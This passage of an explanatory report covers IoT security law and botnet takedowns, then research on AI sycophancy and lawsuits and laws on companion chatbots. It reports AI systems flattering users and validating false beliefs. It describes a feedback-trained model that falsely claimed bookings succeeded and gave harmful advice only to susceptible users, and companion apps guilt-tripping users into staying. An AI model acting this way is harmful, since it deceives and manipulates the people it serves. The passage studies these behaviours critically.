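The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. It covers almost anything with software in it, including baby monitors and smartwatches (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw they know attackers are exploiting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the timetable. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning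 about the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for a flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to ENISA and to national cybersecurity teams, which can warn their counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale.

The rest of the law will not apply until December 2027, according to Brombach (2026) in *CRA Reporting*. Makers will then have to sell products with secure default settings and normally supply security updates for at least five years. These duties will probably matter more than the reports, because reporting a problem doesn't fix it. As with car recalls, the reporting deadlines start only when the maker becomes aware of a problem.

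### Removing malware by court order

The state can also remove malware from devices that their owners have not cleaned. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice announced an operation against a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices. Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, had built the botnet and given its customers a web application with a menu of malicious commands. With a court's permission, the FBI took control of the botnet's servers and sent the infected devices a command to disable the malware. The hackers tried to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic, but failed.

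Since December 2016, American judges have been able to issue a single warrant covering hacked computers in many court districts. Senator Ron Wyden tried to block this change, partly because it let the government break into the computers of hacking victims. The owners have not consented to this and may not know about it. A badly written command could disable a device that somebody relies on, and officials who are allowed to delete malware might later ask to look at other files.

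This objection is stronger against searching a device than against disabling malware the owner never agreed to have. In the 2024 operation, the FBI said that it had tested its commands, that they collected no content from the devices, and that it would notify American owners through their internet providers. Judges could require these safeguards in every warrant. An owner would have more reason to complain if the government knew about the infection and left the device under a criminal's control.

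Remote removal does not always last. In an earlier operation, which the department announced in January 2024, the FBI removed malware from hundreds of routers and blocked reinfection, but the block disappeared if the owner restarted the router. Most of these routers were so old that their makers no longer supplied security updates.

### Television boxes infected before sale

A ban on default passwords does not help when the manufacturer installs the malware. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes, which Google and other companies dismantled in late October 2026. Google concluded with high confidence that Videostrong Technology, a Chinese manufacturer, had deliberately built and run the botnet and sold criminals access to it.

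The criminals used the boxes, without the owners' knowledge, to fake views of online adverts and to supply "residential proxies", which send a stranger's internet traffic through a household's connection. A fraudster who breaks into somebody's account through such a proxy appears to be in an ordinary home, and an investigator who follows the trail will reach the owner of the box, who is also a victim. The malware could also steal account details and take screenshots, according to *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026).

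Google requires makers of Android devices to pass security tests. Videostrong, which makes TV boxes, got around them by loading the XCPE malware when the buyer first switched on the box, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). XCPE also switched off Google's built-in malware scanner. Restarting a device removes Mirai, but XCPE reinstalls itself from a protected part of the storage.

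A careful shopper could easily have bought such a box. One brand that carried the malware, MECOOL, became popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed it in 2023. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) found another suspect brand, Superbox, on sale through Best Buy and Walmart for around $400. Superbox attracted buyers with cheap access to pirated channels, so some buyers were not entirely innocent, but they did not agree to help with fraud by wanting free television.

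XCPE alone had more than twice as many devices as Mirai at its peak. Google also expected that shutting down the servers of the criminals who had bought access would cut them off from at least 10 million other infected devices. It had already sued the alleged operators of a similar botnet, BADBOX 2.0, in July 2025. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of web domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy company whose network Google estimated at 2 million devices or more. Companies and police now work together on large takedowns, which is progress, but the effects may be brief because Google has observed that proxy companies that lose part of their network buy capacity from competitors.

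### Who can fix it most cheaply

The maker of a device can usually deal with an ordinary security flaw more cheaply than the owners or their internet provider can. Suppose a company sells a million cameras, and giving each one its own password costs 50 cents, or $500,000 in total. If every owner instead spent half an hour changing the password, their time would be worth $10 million at $20 an hour, and many would never do it. If a fifth of the cameras became infected and the internet provider quarantined each one for $15, it would spend $3 million, and it might have to start again when the next malware appeared. With these invented numbers, quarantine is cheaper than separate passwords only if fewer than about 3% of the cameras ever become infected, and it begins after some of the damage is done.

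Once the cameras are in people's homes, the cheapest first step is still for the maker to send automatic updates, if it can. If it can't, or has gone out of business, the internet provider is the next best choice. Court-ordered removal makes sense as a last resort for malware that providers cannot deal with.

When the maker is dishonest, protecting buyers falls to the companies between them and the maker. Google has banned Videostrong from building certified Android devices and tightened its tests. Shops could refuse to stock boxes without certification, although XCPE shows that certification can fail too. Checking who can be trusted helps here because the maker is the source of the danger.

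Vetting the people who buy cameras and television boxes would not keep those devices out of botnets. Mirai's operators did not need to buy the cameras they used, and the owners would have passed any reasonable check. An honest user's computer could similarly become the base for an AI agent's attack on somebody else. Identity checks would be more useful at the companies that rent out household internet connections, because their customers do include criminals.

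## AI assistants whose flattery harms users and pleases them

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice. A sycophantic assistant may accept a user's incorrect arithmetic, or tell a user who has treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong. The user can read the whole answer and still come away misled and pleased. Users tend to like such answers, and developers train assistants partly on what users like.

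### How ratings turn into flattery

Training on approval takes three steps. First, people choose which of two answers they prefer, or give single answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They can't rate every answer that training produces, so the developer next trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict their judgments as a score. Finally, the assistant answers many questions, the preference model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

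A slight bias among raters can grow at the last step, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Preference models commonly assume that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is an answer's score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user holds a false belief, and that raters choose the answer that agrees with it 55% of the time and the answer that corrects it 45% of the time. Agreement then scores about 0.2 points higher, because ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. Training multiplies the odds that the assistant agrees by e^(0.2β), where β is how strongly the developer optimises for the score. If the assistant agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before this training, the results are:

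| Strength of optimisation (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |

The raters were almost evenly split, and none of them wanted a flattering assistant. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is 0.2 points in this example. A developer would have to limit the penalty to cases where the user is wrong, because an assistant penalized for all agreement will start to contradict people who are right.

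### What OpenAI's tests missed

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of what went wrong.

The update added a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

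OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test required for launch measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the model.

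OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback, which had helped cause the fault, also helped reveal it, probably because this flattery was crude enough for many people to notice.

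### Whether users' preferences are to blame

OpenAI's account fits the theory that approval ratings cause sycophancy, but they may not be the main cause in other models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. When the models had only learned to imitate sample answers, they already scored at least 92% as high on three sycophancy tests as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than users' taste for agreement. The two explanations overlap, however, because developers take some sample answers from existing models, which people's ratings may have shaped.

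In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets of people's choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

The exception is worrying. When users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on competing answers, had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. In a collection with annotators recruited from five countries to represent diverse values, the gap was −2.3 points, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. This is one of many comparisons, so the result may partly reflect chance. But people are probably poor judges of advice about their own quarrels, and they are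 the ones who give the thumbs-up ratings.

Giving a trained model personal information about the user can make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### What flattery does to people in a dispute

The first version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on questions whose answers users can't simply look up, such as whether they owe their sister an apology. The models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not in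 the wrong 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed potentially harmful actions, such as lying or self-harm, in 47% of the answers that clearly took a side.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had blamed the writer, and read an AI answer that supported or criticised them. In the second, they spent eight rounds discussing a real dispute from their past with a flattering or critical chatbot. The table compares the flattered and criticised groups.

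| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, they added a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 people. They told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Labeling answers as AI-written would therefore do little to protect them.

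The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. In the second one, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some of the difference may therefore come from harsh criticism making people feel guilty. Nobody heard the other side of the disputes in this experiment, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The first experiment is stronger on this point because outsiders had already judged the disputes. Both experiments measured people's intentions shortly after they read the answers, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

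### Potential and actual harm in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations. The first filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the harms they counted fell on people whom a background check would have little reason to stop.

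They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that a government agency is following them.
- Value judgement distortion, where the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, where the AI takes over personal decisions, for example by writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

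A conversation is potentially harmful if it could distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions, and actually harmful only if it does. For example, a user might ask Claude to write a break-up message and then not send it, or send it and find that it expressed their feelings well. Most transcripts don't show what happened next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm.

Severe potential for distortion was rare. It was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that would be about 76,000 a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

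The researchers counted harm as actual when the user expressed regret or described acting on a false belief. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, or 48,000 and 18,000 in every 100 million. These are probably underestimates, because someone who sends a disastrous message may never tell Claude about it. Users who had adopted false beliefs had ended relationships and lost money, and most still held the beliefs. Claude seldom invented the falsehood. More often, the user proposed it, Claude agreed enthusiastically, and the user built on that agreement.

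Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. The share fell well below average only when users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, and in those conversations users often expressed regret.

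### Models that manipulated only susceptible users

An earlier experiment suggests that training on user approval can produce behavior worse than general flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. These users disliked hearing that a flight-booking tool had failed, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, some simulated users rewarded the model for supporting their harmful desires, and it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft.

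The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference between this model and the original. A customer survey would have detected little more, because the model treated the other 98% well and the susceptible users approved of the advice they received.

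Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the model's test scores. When another AI removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling. No real people took part, and gullibility may be easier to recognise in an AI playing a patient than in a real person. The model was also weak by today's standards. A more capable one might be better at spotting susceptible users, but developers now have better ways to detect the problem.

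### How newer models score

Newer models appear less sycophantic, at least where developers have worked on the problem. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate across all topics rose to 18% when users argued with its advice, so users who most need an unwelcome answer may be the least likely to get it.

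Anthropic then trained new models on invented relationship problems. A copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles, so the grades did not depend on the person in the dispute. Anthropic tested the models on real conversations in which earlier versions had already begun to flatter the user. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, and it used its own models as graders.

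Sycophancy also varies widely between companies' models. On posts about moral dilemmas where the user stated a view with moderate confidence, *SWAY* (2026) gave Llama and Mistral models sycophancy scores of 0.64 and 0.68, while Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus scored about 0.2. Such scores may not describe what ordinary users see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared chat websites with the programming interfaces that software developers use on the same 1,000 prompts and found different rates of sycophancy.

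### Whether users really want to defer

High approval could mean that people want an AI to decide for them. Sharma and colleagues take this possibility seriously and point out that deferring to an adviser, such as a doctor, is often sensible. A tired parent who asks Claude to choose a birthday present loses nothing important, and treating every such request as a sign of a problem would be condescending.

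But people defer freely only if they know what they are deferring to. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. They wanted an outside opinion and believed they had received it. The low ratings from people who regretted following Claude's advice also suggest that some deference goes further than users would want. These ratings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the researchers identified many of the cases by the regret itself, and people who regret a conversation will rate it badly.

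Ratings also come too early. A user can rate a message to an estranged brother as soon as Claude writes it, but may need a month to find out whether it helped. Training on immediate approval cannot reflect what happens in that month.

The Claude study is observational, so it cannot show that distortion caused the high ratings. People who ask for validation may give high ratings whatever answer they get, and few users rate conversations at all. The share of rated conversations that were flagged rose during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or their willingness to confide had changed. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues provide some of the missing causal evidence. They assigned people to flattery at random, and the flattered group gave higher ratings. Together, the two studies make it likely that flattery raises approval, but how often it does lasting damage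 is much less certain.

### Complaints and satisfaction scores as warnings

Complaints about a product can warn its maker only if users notice the harm. Most harm from Vioxx went unreported, but a user harmed by a flattering assistant may send in praise, which is worse than silence because it raises the average rating. Suppose that users approve of 80% of ordinary conversations and 90% of harmfully flattering ones. If the harmful ones rise from 1% to 5% of all conversations, overall approval rises from 80.1% to 80.5%, which looks to the developer like a small improvement.

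Complaints helped expose the GPT-4o update, and users give lower ratings to advice they regret acting on. A rise in complaints is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but a low number is poor evidence that an assistant is safe. Verifying users' identities would not make their ratings more reliable, because most people who approve of bad advice are honest.

Developers need measures that do not depend on how the user feels at the end of a conversation. They can test assistants on disputes that outsiders have already judged, as Cheng and colleagues did, or ask users several weeks later what happened. They can also give more weight to expert testers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour such as deception or unreliability even when user trials look good.

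Keeping such a promise may be expensive. In the experiments, people rated the critical chatbot's answers lower and were less inclined to use it again. A developer that removes flattery should expect its satisfaction scores to fall somewhat, and may lose customers to a rival that still flatters users. A social media company might face the same losses if it stopped ranking posts by engagement. Managers who treat every fall in satisfaction as a fault will be tempted to restore the flattery.

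## Companion chatbots and the duty to protect their users

A companion chatbot is designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi offer characters that act as a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or a therapist. A companion may talk to the same lonely person every night for a year, so its flattery could do more harm than that of an assistant that misleads someone about a single quarrel.

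The characters usually run on ordinary language models. A user or developer writes a description of the character, and the app sends it to the model with the recent conversation each time the user writes a message. Many apps also store facts about the user, such as a sister's name or a bad day at school, and insert them later so the character seems to remember. Some give the character a face and a voice, or send notifications that restart the conversation.

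General assistants such as ChatGPT can become companions too, because they write in the first person, recall earlier chats and tend to agree with people, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) explains. According to this briefing for state legislators, about half of teenagers have used a companion chatbot and 11% use one every day.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

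Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that her son had spent months talking to the app's characters, sometimes in romantic and sexual conversations, and had withdrawn from the people around him. She also alleged that the company had designed the characters to seem human and had failed to warn parents of the danger. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

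The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the characters' words much as it protects the dialogue in a video game. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, saying she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that early stage. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

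The case settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. By then, Character.AI had announced a ban on users under 18. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for stricter laws, reports that Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to the company's technology. The threat of lawsuits may do little to restrain a company that can go bankrupt while its technology passes to somebody else.

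### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to harm themselves or others. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and limits on OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves. The courts have not yet ruled.

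In June, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* described a suit by a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. Florida had already filed a separate suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In April, the state's attorney general had opened an investigation into whether ChatGPT helped a man suspected of a mass shooting at a university. If it did, the user in that case was the source of the harm.

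OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers that many rival products lack. It added that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or practical tasks, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). This average gives little information about the heaviest users. If 2% of teenagers spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent ten minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

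### Why the plaintiffs blame marketing and design

The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, which generally lets an attorney general win by showing that a company misled people about its product. The state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The First Amendment gives false advertising little protection. ChatGPT's friendliness matters to these cases because a vulnerable person may give more weight to advice from a chatbot that seems to care, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* explains.

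Families more often claim that the design was defective. This focuses the court on features such as memory or missing age checks rather than on whether the company had a right to publish a particular sentence. This approach worked against Character Technologies, but the free-speech question is still open. The California committee's staff cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that constitutional protection weakens as software makes choices that no person made. On the other side, they cite the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who note that a model may well convey human ideas when individuals or small groups outside the company carefully shape its output to reflect their own views.

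Companies also deny that their chatbots caused the harm, and blame the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms by getting round its safeguards and using it without a parent's permission, which it called "misuse".

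That word puts Adam in the same category as a criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing malware. The argument is weak when the user is a suicidal teenager, because a company that accepts 13-year-olds as users has to expect that some will ignore its terms, and those in crisis may be the most likely to do so. It may have some force against an adult who disables a safeguard after a clear warning.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, filed three new suits against OpenAI in October and expects them to join a group of cases that a San Francisco court is handling together. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His father alleges that a few philosophical conversations over three months convinced his son that he could not have a good life.

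### How often companions help or harm

Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a short conversation with one made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did and more than watching videos did. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

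Heavy use looks less healthy. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most tended to be lonelier at the end and to socialise less. But participants largely chose how long to spend on it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

The rate of serious harm is much harder to estimate. According to the committee's briefing, OpenAI's data suggest that about 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania, and one psychiatrist in San Francisco had treated 15 patients with delusional symptoms after long chatbot use. Some of these people would presumably have been ill anyway.

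A chatbot could cause or prevent hundreds of suicides a year without anyone detecting the effect. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI released that figure, and about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. Nobody could detect that change in national statistics, and lawsuits cannot show whether the chatbot is raising or lowering the risk, because people it helped have no reason to sue.

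Many bereaved families can read transcripts of what the chatbot wrote in the weeks before the death. The transcripts can't prove what would have happened without the chatbot, but they are far better evidence about one person than the clinical trial averages that the families of Vioxx patients relied on.

### What the laws require

LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve American states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. California and New York have now passed two each. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, and a New York law in force since November 2025 protect users of all ages. The newer laws protect only people under 18. Newsom signed California's, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's on 28 October.

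| Duty | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 | California, Adam's Law | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is an AI | If a reasonable person could be misled | At the start, then every three hours | Repeatedly, in language suited to children | Chatbot may not pretend to be human |
| Respond to suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service | Also connect the child to a helpline or notify a parent | Chatbot may not encourage self-harm |
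| Limit use | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | None | One hour a session and two a day, unless a parent changes this | Chatbot may not put engagement above safety |
| Check age | No | No | Yes, or treat every user as a child | Yes, with a method that needs no official ID |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every two years, starting by 2029 | No |

Adam's Law also makes companies assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and families can sue over actual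 harm.

Under Adam's Law, a company whose chatbot detects a threat of self-harm can either alert the child's parents or connect the child to a helpline. The law clearly requires the company to tell a parent only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, instead reports that the company must alert parents when its chatbot detects a threat. The law also deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors, probably from January 2027, but the duties that replace them don't start until July. Unless another law fills the gap, Californian children will have fewer protections for six months.

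New York's newer law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans 12 categories of features. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, it bars chatbots from simulating companionship with a minor or using personal information that the minor gave them more than 12 hours earlier. These rules come close to banning companion chatbots for children. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

No U.S. federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. A bipartisan bill, the GUARD Act, would ban companion chatbots for minors nationwide, according to Tech Times, but Congress has not passed it. The European Union's AI Act requires that users be told they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, and bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Italy's data protection authority acted earlier, using privacy law to block Replika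 in February 2023. In 2025 it fined the app's maker €5 million, partly because the company had not checked users' ages.

### Exemptions and lobbying

California's definition of a companion chatbot leaves out customer-service bots, video game characters and standalone voice assistants. Adam's Law also exempts chatbots that universities provide only for education, or that employers provide only to staff. Until 2032, companies with annual revenue under $500 million do not need an audit. Most firms that make only companion apps are probably well below that, so the audits will cover OpenAI and Google but miss many of the apps that sell romance and friendship.

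Industry pressure weakened SB 243. An early version required independent audits, but the trade group TechNet says legislators dropped this requirement after companies explained its cost and the risk to their secrets. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports that James Steyer, head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, called the law "heavily watered down". Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the day he signed SB 243, saying it might lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors.

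In January 2026 Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). Other child-safety groups objected to a company writing its own rules, and the two sponsors dropped the campaign. Legislators then used the measure's framework as the starting point for Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported.

Companies won further changes over the summer. The June draft of Adam's Law required annual audits, allowed punitive damages and gave approved researchers access to audit data. The final version requires audits every two years and omits the provisions on punitive damages and researcher access. But legislators also added the bans on romance and emotional reliance, which brought the law closer to what a teachers' union had requested. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that the Senate passed the law 39 to 0 and the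 Assembly 64 to 4.

The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that a draft covered homework tools, coding assistants and shopping bots. The objection was reasonable, and the enacted law refers to "AI companions" instead of "advanced chatbots". Some lobbying is less innocent. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state laws that exempt some of their key products.

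### Which duties are likely to work

Disclosure probably does little for someone who is already attached to a chatbot. Research quoted by the California committee suggests that users often know a companion is not a person and still find the relationship meaningful. Character.AI told users that everything its characters said was made up, and Sewell's mother alleges that he became attached anyway. In the *Science* experiments, labelling an answer as AI-written did not weaken the effect of its flattery.

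A reminder every three hours will rarely reach a teenager who uses ChatGPT for 15 minutes. It might help the heaviest users, but they can dismiss it. The time limits in Adam's Law are stronger. They also have a technical justification, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Neither measure would necessarily have changed the few conversations that Mathias Habib's father describes.

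Crisis referrals are sensible, but a company can include them in its policy and still fail to deliver them. In October 2026 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers and found that it did not reliably recommend a helpline or a professional to users in crisis. Even when referrals are delivered, they may not protect the user. In the Raine case, OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam more than 100 referrals, but his parents say it also encouraged him between those referrals.

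Bans on harmful features deal with the chatbot's behaviour directly, and regulators can test whether apps comply with some of them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with guilt, pleading or some other tactic to keep them talking. In experiments, these tactics led users to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. To enforce a ban on such tactics, an inspector could type the same goodbyes into any app and count the replies that break it.

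Flattery and simulated companionship are harder to define. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might make its chatbot cold towards a child who needs comfort. Strict rules could also push teenagers towards apps that ignore the rules.

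Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. This duty could cover manipulative features that nobody has invented yet. But a company may learn what "reasonable" means only when a court decides a case, perhaps years after a child has died. Adam's Law combines the two approaches by banning listed behaviours and requiring companies to reduce any risks they find in their own assessments. Its first audits are due by 2029, so there won't be good evidence on whether the combination works for some time.

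### Age checks and privacy

A chatbot company checks a child's age to protect that child, unlike a gun dealer, who vets customers to protect other people from them. The child may not want the protection, and may borrow an older brother's account to get around the check.

Age checks also affect adults. Suppose an app has 100 million users, a tenth of them under 18, and estimates age from a photograph of the user's face, misclassifying 5% of children and 5% of adults. It would treat 500,000 children as adults and 4.5 million adults as children. Those adults would have to accept a restricted chatbot or prove their age another way, often with an identity document.

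Identity documents are risky to collect. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photographs, held for age checks. The risk is greater with a companion app, where a leak could connect a person's legal name to conversations about sex, illness or suicide. If asked for a document, some adults would stop using the app, including people who have nobody else to talk to. New York tries to limit the danger by requiring companies to offer an age check that needs no official document and to delete the age data after use.

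California's method reveals less about users. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the device will send apps only the child's age bracket, one of four, without a name or date of birth. The bracket will be wrong if the parent skips the question or the child uses somebody else's device, but the method does not require a new database of passports and face scans.

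Companies in California can also avoid age checks by giving every user the child protections. Adults would find some of these irritating, particularly the two-hour daily limit, which the company could lift only for people it actually knew to be adults. But adults need some protection too. The California committee's list of cases includes a 23-year-old in Texas who, according to a lawsuit, died in July 2025 after a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. An accurate age check would have left him without the protections that both states now give to children.

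## AI agents that broke into real systems during authorised tests

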